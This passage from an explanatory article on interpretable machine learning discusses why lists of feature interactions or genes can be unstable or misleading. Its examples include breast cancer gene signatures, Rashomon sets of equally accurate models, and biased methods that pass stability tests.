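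### No interactions to find

If there are no real interactions, fixed-length lists from separate samples will be nearly random, and no part of them will be reliable.

Kuskova and colleagues found unstable interactions in World Bank data on economic development. They predicted that investment would modulate the effect of natural-resource income on economic growth. Investment ranked first in one training run, but trade openness ranked first in another. The estimated effects were small and changed direction between runs. The candidate features were not highly correlated, so interchangeable features were not the obvious explanation. The network also predicted new data slightly worse than a model without interactions (mean squared error of 1.26 versus 1.19).

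Comparing the model with an additive one helps to distinguish interchangeable features from the absence of an interaction. If two features are interchangeable, an interaction involving either should improve the predictions, but if there is no interaction, none of the selected ones should. A real but very weak interaction may also fail to improve predictions, so Kuskova and colleagues conclude only that there is no evidence of a strong, stable interaction. The short, changing lists that Gao and Sun obtained from credit data have a similar explanation.

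If a few of the selected interactions are real and the rest only fill the remaining places in the list, low overlap is a reason to distrust some entries but not all. The two groups can be separated by how often each interaction is selected.

### More real interactions than places on the list

If there are far more than eight real interactions of similar strength, two lists of eight can share nothing and both be entirely correct.

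In *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005) ranked 5,852 genes by how strongly their activity in 96 patients correlated with whether the cancer spread within five years. Allowing about 10 percent false discoveries, they found 1,234 genes related to the outcome, but the published list they were examining contained only 70. If two studies each picked 70 of the 1,234 at random, their lists would share about four genes, even though about 90 percent of the genes on each list would be related to the outcome.

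The actual lists overlapped more than random picks would. Ein-Dor and colleagues repeatedly selected the top 70 genes using data from 77 of the 96 patients. Two such lists shared 33.7 genes on average, but any two groups of 77 had at least 58 patients in common. When the researchers drew patients with replacement to imitate separate samples, the average overlap fell to 12.2 genes.

Noise and small differences between genes' correlations also contributed. With 77 patients, the typical error in a correlation was about 0.1, while the leading genes' correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.5. A gene ranked around 1,000th had a real chance of entering the top 70 in another sample.

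Ein-Dor and colleagues then built classifiers from lower-ranked groups of 70 genes. Seven of these groups, from genes ranked 71st to 770th, predicted the outcome as well as the top 70. They had only 19 patients for testing, too few to detect a modest difference in accuracy. But when they divided the patients in 1,000 other ways, more than 70 percent of the divisions produced at least one lower-ranked group that did as well as the top 70.

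Later work found that different gene lists can lead to similar predictions. *Concordance among Gene-Expression–Based Predictors for Breast Cancer* compares five predictors on the same 295 patients and reports that most agreed closely, although their gene lists had little in common. In Kim's data, classifiers built from two random groups of 300 patients gave the same prediction for 94.6 percent of new patients, even though gene lists from groups of this size barely overlapped.

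In such cases, the mistake is to treat the list as complete. A doctor can still use the predictions, but a drug developer who studies only the 70 listed genes will miss hundreds of others that could equally have been listed. Comparing longer lists helps to show whether overlap is low for this reason. If there are many more real interactions than places on the list, overlap should rise well above chance as the list grows, but if there are no real interactions, it will stay near chance at every length.

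### Equally accurate models with different interactions

If several models predict equally well but contain different interactions, there may be no single list of interactions to find, even with unlimited rows. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Exploring the Cloud of Feature Interaction Scores in a Rashomon Set* that interactions from one model are untrustworthy for this reason. A Rashomon set is all models of a given type whose error is within a chosen tolerance of a reference model's.

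Li and colleagues illustrate the idea with the quadratic equation ax² + bx + c = 0. One model could calculate the solution with a plus sign before the square root, and another the solution with a minus sign. Both solve the equation without error, but a, b and c interact differently in the two formulas. The example works only because the task accepts either solution. If the outcome is a single number, such as a price, two models that predict its average perfectly for every combination of features must be the same function, so they have the same interactions.

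With ordinary data, the freedom comes instead from the tolerance and from combinations of features that never occur. For mean squared error, if a model's error exceeds the lowest possible error by ε, its predictions differ from the best possible ones by √ε (root mean square). With independent features, no interaction's strength can then be off by more than √ε. If ε is 1 percent of the outcome's variance, an interaction with a strength below a tenth of the outcome's standard deviation may be present in one such model and absent from another, while a much stronger interaction has to appear in all of them.

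The three models of Fiat 500 prices differed by 0.9 percentage points in the variation they explained. Leaving out one interaction with a strength of 9 or 10 percent of the standard deviation could produce that difference. Models with similar accuracy can therefore differ a lot in the weak interactions they include.

Li and colleagues tested how much interaction scores can vary, using a neural network that predicted from their records whether 7,214 criminal defendants in Florida would reoffend. To score a pair of features, they replaced both with unrelated values, measured how much the error rose, and subtracted the increases from replacing each alone. They looked for other accurate models in three ways, and two of these show the contrast clearly. In one, they trained the network from different random starting weights. In the other, they searched deliberately, rescaling the inputs of a trained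 network for as long as its error stayed within 0.05 of the original.

| Pair | Range from random starts | Range from deliberate search |
|---|---|---|
| age, race | −0.000008 to 0.000006 | −0.0009 to 0.0021 |
| age, prior offenses | −0.000010 to 0.000012 | −0.0012 to 0.0020 |
| age, gender | −0.000020 to 0.000017 | −0.0018 to 0.0013 |

The search found ranges 85 to about 200 times as wide, and each includes zero. But the tolerance of 0.05 is about 25 times the largest score in the table, so a network could lose any of these interactions and easily remain in the set. Accuracy at this tolerance therefore does not determine such weak interactions, though strong ones may not be equally uncertain.

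Retraining this network many times from random starts on the same data barely changes the scores, partly because the training procedure keeps finding similar networks. The deliberate search found networks with different scores that predict about as well. An analyst who tested stability only by retraining might therefore mistake the scores for a property of the data.

### A method that always returns the same list

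High overlap alone does not show that a method is reliable. A method that ignores the data and always returns the first eight pairs in column order has an overlap of 1.00 at every sample size. Correcting for chance makes no difference, since Kuncheva's index also equals 1 for identical lists. Yet if eight of the 28 pairs in an eight-feature table are real and the column order is arbitrary, the list will contain only about two real pairs.

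Nobody would use this method, but a useful one can have a weaker form of the same fault. Suppose that each observed score is the sum of three parts:

observed score = true score + bias + noise

The noise shrinks as the sample grows, while the bias, which differs between candidates, stays the same. The lists therefore settle on the candidates with the highest sum of true score and bias. Overlap approaches 1 whether the bias is zero or large enough to determine the whole list.

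Any tendency a method has regardless of the sample can cause bias. TabPFN-2, for instance, uses the same pretrained weights for every table. Gao and Sun found that pairs of models trained on separate data reproduced each other's weak false patterns and false interactions between correlated features. Kuskova and colleagues warn that two training runs can produce the same wrong answer if the true interaction has a higher order than the model can represent. They also warn that leaving the true modulator out of the candidates may go unnoticed.

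Kim's results include a clear case of stable errors. With 500 patients in each training group, two classifiers gave the same prediction for 96.5 percent of new patients, but even the best type of classifier was wrong about 34.7 percent of patients on average. Classifiers that disagree so rarely must make most of their mistakes on the same patients. The TabDistill comparison includes a milder example for interaction lists. The Fourier index had the highest average overlap of the seven indices but ranked worst for regression error.

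Some simple tests can expose these biases. Shuffling the outcomes among the rows would reveal the column-order method's bias, because its list would not change. Shuffling would not reveal a method that reports part of a strong main effect as an interaction, because it also removes the main effects. Friedman and Popescu generate artificial outcomes from an additive model, which keeps the main effects but has no interactions, so a false interaction of this kind would reappear.

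An analyst can also add an artificial interaction of known strength to the outcomes and check whether the method selects it. If the method misses a strong interaction, it is too insensitive for the stability of its selections to be good evidence of reliability.

### Stability and accuracy across many methods

Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, studied how stable common explanations are on 25 tabular datasets. They included several kinds of explanation, such as rankings of single features and divisions of the rows into clusters, but not interactions. To compare 14 methods of ranking features, they randomly split each dataset into training and test rows 100 times, retrained the models each time, and measured how much the top features changed.

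The rankings were often unstable, and less stable than the models' predictions. Different methods also tended to rank different features highly on the same data. No method was the most stable on every dataset, and simple models were not always more stable than complex ones.

Stability scores could differ widely between methods on the same dataset. On a set of DNA measurements, permutation importance for random forests scored above 0.9, while all the other methods scored below 0.3. Permutation importance measures how much shuffling a feature's values harms the predictions. Ties are one possible explanation for its high score, as they were for MCIR's unchanging top ten. This dataset has more features than rows, so shuffling most of the features may not change the forest's accuracy, which would leave those features tied.

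Gan and colleagues tested whether more accurate models have more stable explanations by fitting a line relating stability to accuracy for each dataset and each method. Most of the lines for datasets were nearly flat, and only two had a statistically significant slope. One of these was for a vitamin production dataset, where neural networks scored close to zero on both stability and accuracy. No method's line had a significant slope after correction for multiple tests.

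The evidence is somewhat weaker than Gan and colleagues' conclusion that predictive accuracy and stability are not associated. Results for the same method varied a lot between datasets, and several methods had positive slopes that the study might have been too small to confirm. The study does show that a stability test is still needed when a model predicts well and, by the same reasoning, that a stable ranking is not a sign of good predictions.

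The study also includes stable explanations that were wrong. On one breast cancer dataset, every method produced clusters that matched the known tumor groups no better than chance, yet the clusters were moderately stable across repetitions.

### Whether stability should be a minimum requirement

Researchers test selected interactions for stability because they have no true list of interactions to compare them with. Allen, Gan and Zheng (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery*, call validation the grand challenge for discoveries made with interpretable machine learning, and review data splitting and stability tests as practical approaches. Gan and colleagues treat stability as a prerequisite, arguing that an explanation is unlikely to be reliable if it changes dramatically after a small change in the data.

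Ein-Dor and colleagues found gene lists that changed from sample to sample, although most of the entries were probably related to the outcome. One objection to a strict stability requirement is that it would have rejected them all. A defender can reply that the requirement should depend on what is claimed about the list. Low overlap counts against the claim "These are the 70 most important genes", because that claim implies that another large sample would give nearly the same 70. "Each of these genes is related to the outcome" implies only that each one will show the same relation in new data, and two lists with no genes in common can both meet that standard.

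Another objection is that someone affected by one particular model, such as a refused loan applicant, is not helped by knowing that a retrained model would have used other interactions. Stability still matters here, but testing it requires keeping the model fixed and repeating only the explanation. If two explanations of the same prediction list different interactions, the applicant has no reason to rely on either, unless both describe the model's function equally well.

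The column-order method meets the stability requirement perfectly. Stability can still be necessary for reliability, since a necessary condition can be easy to meet, but it is a poor way to choose between methods because a method can always improve its score by responding less to the data. Using stability to rule out methods, and accuracy or recovery of known interactions to choose among the rest, would reduce this problem.

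A stability test is more informative when unreliable methods pass it less often. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all lists are reliable and 90 percent of those pass.

| Share of unreliable lists that pass | Chance that a list is reliable if it passes | Chance that it is reliable if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 75% | 13% |
| 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 90% | 50% | 50% |

If shared biases are common, many unreliable lists pass. If 60 percent of them do, passing raises a list's chance of being reliable only from 50 to 60 percent, though failing is still fairly strong evidence against it. Kuskova and colleagues likewise treat instability as strong evidence that a method has not recovered an interaction reliably, and stability as only provisional support. Their position assumes that reliable lists rarely fail, which is reasonable when a few interactions are much stronger than the rest, but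 not when eight are chosen from a hundred that are almost equally strong.

A biased method is less likely to pass the test if more than the sample is varied. Allen and colleagues suggest fitting several kinds of model and checking whether the interpretations agree. Boosted trees and neural networks make different systematic errors, so an interaction found by both is less likely to be an artifact of either. But if two features are nearly identical in the data, no kind of model can reliably tell them apart, and several may pick the same wrong one because of how the software breaks ties or orders the columns.
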